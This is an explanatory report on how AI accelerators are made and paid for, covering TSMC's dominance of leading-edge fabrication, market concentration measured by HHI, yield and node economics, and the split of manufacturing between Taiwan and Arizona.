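# The concentration of chip manufacturing and the division of profit between chip fabricators and AI developers

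## How an AI chip is made and who is paid for it

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures almost all advanced accelerators but does not design them. It rarely deals with the companies that train frontier models on them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The supply chain between TSMC and these developers includes chip designers, memory makers, server assemblers and cloud providers, and each takes a share of what the developers' customers eventually pay.

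This chain matters to governments as well as investors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while computing hardware is physical and comes from a supply chain in which a few companies dominate the key steps. Whoever controls one of those steps may be able to charge a high price or refuse to supply certain buyers.

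### Why design and manufacture separated

In the industry's early decades, a company that wanted to sell chips usually had to build its own plant, or fab, to make them. Intel and Samsung still both design and manufacture chips. TSMC opened in 1987 solely as a foundry, a manufacturer of chips to other companies' designs. This allowed "fabless" companies to design chips without owning a fab.

Much of the case for separating chip design from manufacturing rests on fixed costs. A fab costs nearly as much to own idle as running, and the owner spends most of the money before selling the first chip. A designer that owned a fab would be left with an empty plant if its one product failed, whereas a foundry can fill the space with another customer's order. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says it made 12,682 products for 534 customers, and that this variety smooths demand and keeps its fabs busy.

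A designer also has to trust its manufacturer with its most valuable secrets, which is awkward if the manufacturer sells competing chips. TSMC has promised since its founding never to sell competing chips. Samsung cannot make that promise because it sells its own chips as well as foundry services.

Nvidia outsources manufacturing to avoid the cost and risk of running plants and to put its resources into design. Its *2026 Annual Report* lists about 42,000 employees, of whom 31,000 work in research and development. The report also describes the risks of outsourcing. Nvidia has less control over how many chips it gets, how good they are and when they arrive, and a competitor may secure scarce foundry capacity first.

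### From design to data centre

The table follows one Nvidia GPU. The suppliers in the manufacturing steps are those that Nvidia names.

| Step | Who does the work | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Server makers and other buyers of its chips |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, and Samsung for some products | Nvidia |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | Nvidia |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Nvidia |
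| Server assembly | Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron, Fabrinet and others | Nvidia, or the company ordering the servers |
| Running the data centre | Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google | AI developers |
| Training and selling the model | AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Businesses and consumers |

Design ends with a set of files that describe every layer of the chip. The foundry uses these files to make masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. Nvidia does this design work itself, while Google shares it with the chip company Broadcom. Google sets the architecture of the TPU, and Broadcom turns that into a layout that a foundry can manufacture and arranges production. Amazon has its own accelerator, Trainium. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that it developed with Broadcom and took from design to production in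 nine months. TSMC also manufactures Jalapeño, according to TechNews' *OpenAI 首款 AI 推理晶片「Jalapeño」亮相，攜手博通設計、台積電生產* (2026). A developer that designs its own chip can avoid paying Nvidia's profit, but it still needs the same foundry.

Fabrication starts with a wafer, a silicon disc that holds many chips. Wafers for advanced chips are 12 inches (300 mm) across. The foundry coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a mask's pattern onto it, and etches or deposits material according to the pattern. It repeats these steps for each layer over several months. It prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography), using machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells.

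A node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes include N7, N5, N3 and N2, named after nominal sizes of 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. The numbers no longer measure any particular feature of the chip, but a lower number means that more transistors fit into the same area and each uses less power. "Leading edge" means the newest one or two nodes in volume production at a given date.

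Some chips on every wafer do not work. The share that do, called the yield, directly affects the cost of each working chip. If all 60 chips on a hypothetical $18,000 wafer worked, each would cost $300. At a yield of 50 per cent, each working chip would cost $600, because the foundry does the same work and charges the same price for the wafer.

The customer usually bears that loss, because foundries ordinarily sell processed wafers rather than finished products. In the second quarter of its fiscal year 2025, for example, Nvidia wrote down low-yielding material for its Blackwell GPUs, which reduced its gross margin.

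A foundry also sells capacity, which is a claim on wafers it has yet to make. New fabs take years to build, so a designer that waits until it needs chips may find no capacity available. Nvidia has experienced lead times of more than 12 months. To secure supply, it has paid premiums and deposits, placed non-cancellable orders, and signed long-term capacity agreements. These commitments still bind Nvidia if demand falls. TSMC's total capacity of more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers a year is a poor measure of the supply of AI chips, because it includes older nodes that no designer would use for an advanced accelerator.

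An accelerator can process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so designers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor. Memory makers design HBM and manufacture its memory layers in their own fabs. They sell HBM as a product, whereas TSMC sells a manufacturing service.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into one working part. In TSMC's main version, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), the pieces sit side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring, which carries data between them far faster than a circuit board could. Packaging was once a cheap, minor step in chipmaking, but it can delay accelerator production because finished processors have to wait if memory or packaging capacity is short. Nvidia similarly warns investors that a shortage of any one component can delay sales of other products meant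 for the same data centre.

Assemblers then build the packaged chips into servers and racks, and at this stage the money becomes harder to trace. Nvidia pays contract manufacturers to assemble its products, but it also sells to companies that build servers. Its direct customers, according to *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, include makers of circuit boards, distributors and original design manufacturers, which build servers for others to sell or use. Many of these customers are Taiwanese, but Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came ultimately from end customers in the United States and Europe. Sales figures by country can therefore mislead readers about who uses the chips.

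The final buyers are usually cloud providers, which put the servers in data centres and charge AI developers to use them. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, with Amazon as its main cloud provider. According to the prospectus it filed before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It must pay much of that regardless of how much its customers use Claude, and many of those customers can cut back or leave at short notice.

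The table leaves out some overlap between the roles of suppliers and customers. Suppliers sometimes help their customers to pay. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes financing for TPU systems in which Broadcom and Google agree to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic, or the data-centre company Fluidstack, stops paying. Lenders then charge less, and Broadcom and Google get more TPUs installed. AI developers are also starting to take over steps from their suppliers. OpenAI has moved into chip design, and Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

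### Three ways to measure the money

These companies' profits can be compared by gross margin or operating margin. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sold. Operating margin is the share left after the company has also paid for research, sales and administration. The two can be far apart, as in this invented example of a fabricator and an AI developer (figures in millions of dollars).

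| | Fabricator | AI developer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Direct cost of what was sold | 40 | 40 |
| **Gross profit** | **60** | **60** |
| Research and development | 10 | 90 |
| Sales and administration | 5 | 20 |
| **Operating profit** | **45** | **−50** |
| Gross margin | 60% | 60% |
| Operating margin | 45% | −50% |

Both companies have a gross margin of 60 per cent, but one is highly profitable and the other loses 50 cents for every dollar of revenue.

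AI developers are especially prone to this gap because of how they account for computing power. Computing power used to answer customers' requests is a direct cost and lowers gross margin, while computing power used to develop the next model counts as research and lowers only operating margin. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's gross margin therefore leaves out most of what it pays for compute.

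Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and machines. Companies spread this cost over the life of the asset as depreciation, so the full amount does not appear in the table in the year of purchase. Suppose the fabricator bought all its machines this year for $50 million and expects them to last five years. Only $10 million counts as a cost this year, and it is already included in the direct cost of $40 million, but the fabricator has paid the full $50 million in cash. Operating profit of $45 million, plus the $10 million of depreciation, which is not a cash payment, minus the $50 million paid for the machines, leaves $5 million before tax and interest. A fabricator that is expanding can therefore report an excellent operating margin and have little cash left.

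Renting moves this spending to another company's accounts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. Capital expenditure alone would therefore greatly understate how much Anthropic, one of the world's largest users of AI chips, needs them.

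### How the foundry's position could reach the AI developer

An AI developer that rents computing power from a cloud provider pays the provider, not TSMC. TSMC can affect the developer only indirectly, through higher prices or shortages passed on by the companies in between.

Nvidia has raised prices on certain products because its suppliers raised theirs. Economic theory describes a less obvious way that concentration can raise prices. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration across the inputs to AI, draws on a 1950 result known as double marginalization, in which a chain of monopolies produces less and charges more than one combined company would. Suppose a chip costs $20 to make, and buyers will take 100 chips minus one for every dollar of the price. A single company that made and sold the chip would earn the most by charging $60, which would sell 40 chips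 for a profit of $1,600. If a manufacturer and a designer each set their own price, the manufacturer charges the designer $60, the designer charges buyers $80, and only 20 chips sell. The two sellers together earn $1,200, so both they and the buyers are worse off. The result assumes that each seller sets a price and lets its customer choose the quantity. Contracts that fix volumes in advance can avoid some of the loss, and when every fab is full, manufacturing capacity limits output.

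Akimitsu nevertheless considers higher prices less dangerous than a loss of supply, because an upstream input usually makes up only a small part of the final product's cost. If a foundry doubled its charge from $1,000 to $2,000 for work on an accelerator that sells for $30,000, passing on the $1,000 increase would raise the accelerator's price by about 3 per cent, whereas without the foundry's work there would be no accelerator to sell.

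That argument holds if the companies in between pass on only their added cost. In a shortage, they may be able to charge whatever the most eager buyer will pay, and the extra profit need not go to the foundry whose capacity is short. They can also decide which customers go without chips. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that a company with its own cloud platform can reserve scarce processors, while newer firms depend on infrastructure that a few incumbents supply. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and trains competing models on the same kind of chip. If most AI developers never buy from the fabricator, how much of the burden of its shortages and profits falls on them, and in what form?

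## How concentrated chip fabrication is, by firm, by step and by place

The burden on AI developers depends partly on whether another company could make the same chips. Market shares give a first indication, and economists often combine them into a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share. A market with one seller scores 10,000 (100²), and one with ten equal sellers scores 1,000 (10 × 10²).

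Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. Since 2023, US competition authorities have considered a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, equivalent to between five and six equal-sized firms. Under their 2010 guidelines, the threshold was 2,500.

### The world's foundries

The market research firm TrendForce estimates foundries' shares of revenue every quarter. According to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), TSMC had 72.5 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9 per cent and SMIC, a Chinese foundry, 5.4 per cent. These three alone give:

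72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² = 5,256 + 35 + 29 = 5,320

*TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) ranks ten foundries that together have 96.5 per cent of the market. Including the other seven raises the concentration score only to about 5,350, equivalent to a market of fewer than two equal-sized firms.

Almost all of that score comes from TSMC. Doubling Samsung's share would raise the HHI by about 100 points if the business came from smaller foundries, but lower it by about 700 if it came from TSMC.

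TSMC's lead is growing. TrendForce's shares for the fourth quarter of 2025, reported in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), give an HHI of about 5,075. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, estimates that TSMC's share rose from 65 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 75 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Its shares give an HHI of about 4,400 for the earlier quarter and about 5,700 for the later one. The two firms' estimates differ a little (for the second quarter of 2026, Counterpoint's share for Samsung is a full point higher than TrendForce's), but the ten-point rise within Counterpoint's series is too large to be a product of the estimation method.

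These are shares of revenue, not wafers. TSMC's revenue grew in the second quarter because it shipped more wafers and its average price rose. A price increase can raise TSMC's share even if no orders move between foundries, so the rise in the HHI probably overstates how fast production is concentrating.

### Drawing the market more widely or more narrowly

The research company IDC uses a wider category, "Foundry 2.0", which covers foundries, companies that make their own non-memory chips, packaging and testing firms, and mask makers. Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, forecast in March that TSMC would have 44 per cent of this market in 2026. That may prove low, since TSMC now expects its revenue to grow by about 44 per cent this year, and IDC had forecast growth of 24 per cent for foundries as a whole. Even a 44 per cent share would put the wider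 market above the 1,800 line, because 44² is 1,936 before any other firm is counted.

Foundry 2.0 is useful for comparing TSMC with the chip industry as a whole, but not for measuring how much choice a designer of AI accelerators has, because most of the companies in it could not make one. IDC describes Infineon and STMicroelectronics, for example, mainly as suppliers to carmakers. Even among foundries, GlobalFoundries and UMC cannot make chips that need a 3 nm process.

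Today's AI accelerators mostly use TSMC's 5 nm, 4 nm and 3 nm processes, and their makers' orders filled all of that capacity in the second quarter. By a rough calculation, TSMC's share of contract manufacturing revenue at 5 nm and below would be about 90 per cent even if all of Samsung's foundry revenue came from those nodes. TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter and earned 69 per cent of its wafer revenue from those nodes, according to *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of its earnings call published by 张. Some of TSMC's revenue comes from packaging and other services, so its wafer revenue from those nodes was probably between $27 billion and $32 billion. Samsung's entire foundry business earned about $3.5 billion in the same quarter.

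That estimate leaves out Chinese foundries and the chips that Intel makes for itself. Omitting Intel matters because it has 2 nm technology. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. At least three firms can therefore make 2 nm chips, but Intel's output for its own processors does little to help Nvidia or Google buy large volumes today.

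Concentration among the sellers of AI accelerators is separate from concentration in fabrication. Akimitsu cites analysts' estimates that one firm, presumably Nvidia, supplies about 86 per cent of accelerators. If Google's TPUs or AMD's GPUs took half of Nvidia's sales, accelerator sales would become much less concentrated, but TSMC would still make nearly all the chips. Samsung has a small share of the fabrication, with orders for an Nvidia accelerator, the Groq 3 LPU.

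| Market | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---:|
| Foundry 2.0, 2026 forecast | TSMC, 44% | at least 1,936 |
| All foundries, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC, 72.5% | about 5,350 |
| Contract manufacturing at 5 nm and below, third quarter of 2026 (rough estimate) | TSMC, about 90% | about 8,000 |
| AI accelerators, by the company that sells them, 2025 | One firm, 86% | at least 7,396 |

A market definition can be too narrow. TSMC has 100 per cent of the market for "N3 wafers" because N3 is TSMC's own name for its 3 nm process. TSMC can also move some capacity between nodes, and it is converting 5 nm equipment to support 3 nm production, so treating each node as a separate market would understate how much 3 nm supply can grow. It would not leave out any competitors, though, because the extra supply also comes from TSMC.

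### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu measures concentration at each step of the AI supply chain, from refined minerals to the use of finished models. The figures come from market researchers, industry bodies and official statistics as of July 2026, and the data and code are public. Where a source groups small companies together, Akimitsu counts them in the size of the market but does not square their combined share, so each HHI is a minimum. Akimitsu labels each figure "measured", "derived", "modeled" or "proxy" to show how directly the data capture the market.

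| Step | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---:|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
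| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration in the AI supply chain rises with distance from the final user, and that the public debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated part of the chain. Geology does not explain the pattern for minerals. China, for example, has about 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 per cent of the world's graphite. Other countries could in principle build their own processing capacity.

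The figure for AI models is the weakest. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. It excludes direct use, such as a business buying from Anthropic or a person using ChatGPT in OpenAI's app. People who choose a routing service are also likely to be those who switch between models most. Chinese models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, which probably does not reflect their share of the world market. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy and warns that it is a snapshot of one platform.

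Revenue shares could be very different. If two developers each had 40 per cent of revenue, the HHI for models would be at least 3,200, well above the figure for cloud infrastructure. Akimitsu's other measure, an HHI of about 490 for 2025, is based on how many frontier models each organisation released, so a model that nobody uses counts as much as one with millions of users. The available evidence does not show that the model market is unconcentrated, although only an extreme split of revenue would make it as concentrated as advanced packaging.

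Another problem is that Akimitsu measures concentration by company for chips but by country for minerals. If every gallium producer in China were a separate company, gallium's country score would still be 9,804. Measured by country, frontier models score about 5,539, not far below cobalt refining at 6,241. Most of the apparent rise from models to minerals could therefore come from the switch in units.

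The comparison is fairer among the steps that Akimitsu measures by company, from model use to EUV machines, and there the scores do rise. But some upstream steps have several suppliers. Five firms make 90 per cent of silicon wafers, and if their shares were equal, the HHI would be about 1,620. For chipmaking equipment as a whole, where five firms have 70 per cent, it could be as low as 980. The equipment figure also shows how a broad category can hide concentration, since it combines ASML's monopoly on EUV machines with many other kinds of equipment. A more cautious version of Akimitsu's finding is that the most concentrated steps are upstream, but not every upstream step is concentrated.

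The definition of advanced packaging is also narrow. CoWoS is TSMC's own name for its process, so a high share for TSMC is not surprising. Because TSMC lacks capacity, it already sends some of the work to ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company. ASE's growth so far has come mainly from attaching the assembly to its base and from testing chips before packaging. IDC expects the full packaging process to add to ASE's growth only later.

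Akimitsu gives no company-level HHI for leading-edge fabrication itself, only the share located in Taiwan, which is 92 per cent.

### From market share to market power

A high HHI does not prove that a company can raise its prices. Akimitsu summarises three 2019 papers that make this point. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warn against inferring market power from concentration and call for detailed study of each industry. Carl Shapiro argues that a market may become concentrated because the most efficient firm wins customers, so researchers need to know why concentration rose. Chad Syverson stresses that estimates of market power depend heavily on how researchers define and measure it, and that estimates based on company accounts rest on strong assumptions.

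Akimitsu answers that each market in the study is a single production step for which buyers have few or no substitutes. This addresses the part of the objection that market boundaries may be meaningless, but it does not explain how TSMC gained its share or whether large customers can resist its prices. Akimitsu accepts this limit and notes that a company with a high share may be unable to raise prices if rivals can enter easily or the buyer is powerful.

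Shapiro's alternative explanation fits much of what happened at the leading edge. Counterpoint Research repeatedly links Samsung's weak position to its yields, and says better yields on Samsung's 2 nm process are the key to winning advanced orders. If more of TSMC's chips work, customers have good reason to choose it at the same price per wafer. TSMC would then have gained its share by being better, but it could still use that position to charge more later.

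Recent price increases are ambiguous evidence of market power, because even a small seller can charge more in a shortage. Zeng reports that TSMC raised wafer prices by more than 5 per cent. Over the same period, some foundries with small market shares raised prices on older nodes by up to 10 per cent, because demand for power chips was strong and the industry was closing older capacity. Samsung also raised its prices for advanced nodes.

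Stronger evidence would come from a period when rivals had spare capacity. If TSMC could raise prices then without losing many orders, that would show its customers had no good alternative. It would also help to know how long a designer needs to move a chip to another foundry, how quickly a rival could add working capacity, and whether TSMC's returns stay high after paying for its fabs. Customer size also matters, because a customer that buys a large part of a fab's output can threaten to take its next design to another foundry, if one can make it.

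TSMC is expanding capacity, whereas a textbook monopolist would hold back output to keep prices up. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in October that the company did not want to leave business to others, and it plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion and equipment this year. This spending does not show that TSMC lacks market power, because a dominant company might also expand quickly to deny its rivals customers.

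### One company and one place

Relying on one company for chips exposes buyers to that company's prices, mistakes and choice of customers, while relying on one place exposes them to earthquakes, war and the decisions of one government. These two kinds of concentration often occur together, but either can change without the other.

Suppose TSMC makes 90 of every 100 advanced wafers, all in Taiwan, and Samsung makes the other ten in South Korea. The HHI is 8,200 by company and 8,200 by country. If TSMC moves production of 30 of those wafers to Arizona, the score by country falls to 4,600 and the score by company stays at 8,200. If a new Taiwanese foundry takes half of TSMC's business instead, the score by company falls to 4,150 and the score by country does not change.

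The common claim that Taiwan has 92 per cent of leading-edge capacity is out of date. Akimitsu takes the figure from a 2021 report by Saif Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson, and both the location of capacity and the meaning of "leading edge" have changed since then. TSMC's first Arizona fab has produced N4 chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. N4 is no longer one of the two newest nodes, but it still matters for AI because Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use it.

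The newest nodes are still made overwhelmingly in Taiwan. TSMC is expanding N2 production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and its first N3 production in the United States will not start until 2027. The table lists its main announced projects for advanced chips. The dates for Arizona's third and fourth fabs come from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), and those for the fifth come from *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026). *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* (TweakTown) covers the plant in Taichung, which will make A14, the 1.4 nm node that follows N2. *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) describes the possible plant in Texas.

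| Site | Process | Status or planned start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | N2 | In production since late 2025 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (two new fabs) | N3 | First half of 2027 and first half of 2028 |
| Taichung, Taiwan | A14 | 2028 |
| Arizona, first fab | N4 | In production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2 nm or better | Equipment due to arrive from September 2027 |
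| Arizona, fourth fab | 2 nm or better | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 |
| Arizona, fifth fab | No process confirmed | Construction began on 4 December 2026; no production date |
| Japan, second fab | N3 | 2028 |
| Brazos County, Texas | 2 nm or better | 2031, if TSMC goes ahead |

By the time Arizona starts making N3 chips, Taiwan will have been making N2 chips in volume for well over a year. A14 is also on Arizona's roadmap, but Taiwan will have it first. Over the next few years TSMC plans 13 more plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan, and five or six abroad. Plant counts track capacity only roughly because plants differ in size, but these suggest that most new capacity will also be in Taiwan.

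TSMC's promised investment in Arizona has grown much faster than its production there. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that the total rose from $12 billion in 2020 to more than $65 billion in 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025. In July 2026 it reached $265 billion, for 12 fabrication and packaging facilities, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). President Trump put it at $365 billion at a ceremony on 4 December, but TSMC then explained that the $100 billion its chairman had mentioned that day was already part of the $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The total has no published spending schedule, so it is a poor guide to Arizona's wafer output in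 any given year.

If processors made at TSMC's Phoenix fabs have to go to Taiwan for packaging, an interruption there would still stop production of the finished accelerators. TSMC plans to build two advanced packaging plants in Arizona, but it is also expanding packaging in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the small city of Taibao is becoming one of the world's largest packaging centres.

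Making chips abroad costs TSMC more. On its October call, the company estimated that its overseas fabs would reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in the next few years, as more of them start up. Two points of third-quarter revenue is about $930 million. TSMC's gross margin that quarter was still 66.4 per cent, down 1.3 points from the previous quarter mainly because the company was starting up N2 production. The extra cost of overseas fabs is therefore similar in scale to the cost of introducing a new node.

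The margin figures do not show how much more an individual wafer costs to make overseas than in Taiwan. The effect on TSMC's overall margin equals the share of its revenue that comes from overseas fabs, multiplied by the difference in margin between those fabs and the ones in Taiwan. A 2-point effect could mean that overseas fabs bring in 10 per cent of revenue at a margin 20 points lower, or 20 per cent of revenue at a margin 10 points lower. The gap should also narrow as new fabs fill up and spread their fixed costs over more wafers. Construction budgets do not show which location is cheaper either, because projects may differ in size and in what their budgets include. The reported cost is $48.5 billion for the Taichung plant and $22.6 billion for the Texas proposal.

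TSMC might control even a fab that a customer owned. Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk plans to build. He said various arrangements were possible, but TSMC would have to run the plant. Such a deal would increase US production of advanced chips, but buyers would still depend on TSMC to make them.

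## Why so few companies can make leading-edge chips

Other companies stay out of leading-edge manufacturing because of the costs a new foundry has to pay before it sells anything, not because of any single patent or licence. These costs are a much smaller burden for a foundry that already has customers. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018 rather than keep paying them. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are now the only companies with 2 nm chips on the market.

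### The cost of a fab and of a node

A leading-edge fab can cost tens of billions of dollars. TSMC's Taichung plant reportedly costs $48.5 billion. TSMC can pay for such plants out of its earnings. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.8 billion, according to 张, and its operations brought in about twice that much cash. Samsung's foundry revenue in the same quarter, about $3.5 billion, could not have covered that spending.

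The fab also needs a process, the many hundreds of steps that turn a blank wafer into working chips. Engineers spend years developing one, running trial wafers and adjusting the steps that fail. TSMC does not publish what each node costs to develop. Its operating expenses, which cover research on all its nodes as well as sales and administration, came to about $3.6 billion in the third quarter, again more than Samsung's foundry revenue.

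How much that cost adds to each wafer depends on volume. If a node costs $10 billion to develop, a foundry that makes 100,000 wafers a month for five years has to recover about $1,700 from each one. At 15,000 wafers a month, that rises to about $11,000. The lower volume is realistic for a challenger. *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) puts the output of 18A, Intel's 2 nm-class process, at up to 15,000 wafers a month at both sites.

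### Defects, and what they cost a latecomer

A die is a single chip cut from the wafer. A simple formula links the yield to the size of the die and the cleanliness of the process:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A is the area of the die in square centimetres, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A × D is therefore the average number of defects on a die. If defects land at random, exp(−A × D) is the probability that a die has none.

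The table applies the formula to an 8 square centimetre die, close to the largest that today's EUV machines can print in one exposure. It uses the earlier example of an $18,000 wafer that holds 60 chips.

| | Leader (0.1 defects per cm²) | Laggard (0.2 defects per cm²) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yield of an 8 cm² die | 45% | 20% |
| Good dies per wafer | 27 | 12 |
| Cost per good die | about $670 | about $1,490 |
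| Yield of a 1 cm² die | 90% | 82% |

At the same wafer price, the laggard's customers pay more than twice as much for each good die. To match the leader's cost per good die, the laggard would have to sell its wafers for about $8,100. On a 1 square centimetre die, the same difference in defects raises the cost by only about 11 per cent. A lagging foundry can therefore compete for phone and laptop processors long before it can compete for large AI accelerators. The first 2 nm products from Samsung and Intel fit this pattern. TechInsights identifies Samsung's as the Exynos 2600, a phone processor, and Intel's as Panther Lake, a laptop processor.

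The formula underestimates the yield of large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than random scatter would. Designers also include spare circuits, so a GPU with a few faulty cores can be sold with those cores switched off. They can also divide a large chip into several small dies and test them before joining them. This reduces a lagging manufacturer's disadvantage in fabrication but makes the designer more dependent on advanced packaging, where TSMC also leads.

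Foundries learn to reduce defects mainly by making chips. Engineers trace each fault to a machine or a step, change it, and check whether the next batch improves. Making more wafers allows more of these trials each week, and making a wider variety of designs exposes faults that a single design would not. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1994 that the cost of making memory chips fell by about 20 per cent each time a company doubled its cumulative output. At that rate, a company with ten times its rival's cumulative output would have about half its rival's unit cost. The estimate's age and its focus on memory make it only a rough guide to logic chips.

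Volume and yield reinforce each other. A better yield makes each working chip cheaper, which attracts customers, and their orders give the manufacturer more wafers to learn from and more money for the next node. The same process has worked against Samsung. Nenni's *TSMC Extends Foundry Lead as AI Chip Demand Surges* cites TrendForce's estimate that only about 20 per cent of Samsung's 3 nm chips worked. Customers left. Samsung's foundry revenue fell 3.9 per cent in 2025, to $12.6 billion, while TSMC's rose 36.1 per cent, to $122.9 billion.

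### Moving a design to another foundry

Customers cannot take their existing design files to a second foundry. Engineers lay out each chip to fit the foundry's process design kit, which sets out the shapes its process can print and how its transistors will behave. To switch foundries, they have to redo the layout, recheck the signal timing, replace ready-made circuit blocks that exist only for the old process, and buy a new set of masks.

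The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing a complex 5 nm chip costs about $540 million. Moving a finished design to a second foundry should cost less, because the architecture stays the same. If the move cost $200 million, it would add $100 per chip for a customer that needed two million chips, and $4,000 per chip for one that needed 50,000. Only large customers can easily afford two foundries. Apple used two in 2015, when Samsung and TSMC made slightly different-sized versions of its A9 phone processor. Tesla is now doing the same with its AI5 chip, according to Forkast, although Samsung will not start volume production until the second half of 2027.

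Time is another obstacle. Intel released version 0.9 of the design kit for 14A, the node after 18A, in October 2026, and analysts expect volume production in the second half of 2028. A customer unhappy with TSMC today can threaten to move a future product, but it can do little to move the chips it needs next year. Foundries also make it easy for existing customers to stay. For example, 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, is fully compatible with 18A designs (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*).

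### Customers' trust

Intel cannot promise, as TSMC does, not to compete with its customers, because it wants AMD and Nvidia as foundry customers and sells processors that compete with theirs. LaPedus, in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*, reports that outside customers accounted for $293 million, or about 5 per cent, of the foundry unit's $5.8 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026, and Intel's own product divisions accounted for the rest. The low share cannot be attributed to distrust alone, because years of delayed manufacturing processes also gave customers good reason to stay away.

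There are signs that distrust has weakened, or that the shortage of capacity now outweighs it. John Vinh, a KeyBanc analyst quoted by LaPedus, believes Intel has won work from AMD and Nvidia as well as Microsoft and OpenAI. It is unclear how much of this work is fabrication and how much is packaging, which requires a customer to reveal less.

### EUV machines from a single supplier

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the previous generation of machines, so it can print much finer lines in one exposure. But it is very hard to produce and direct. ASML's machines produce it by firing a laser at tiny droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machines keep its whole path in a vacuum and focus it with extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss.

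ASML's older competitors, Nikon and Canon, never brought an EUV production machine to market. In 2012 ASML's largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, agreed to buy shares in the company and pay for part of its research. In 2024 ASML sold 44 EUV machines for about €8.3 billion, or nearly €190 million each. A competitor would have to reproduce both ASML's work and that of specialist suppliers such as Zeiss.

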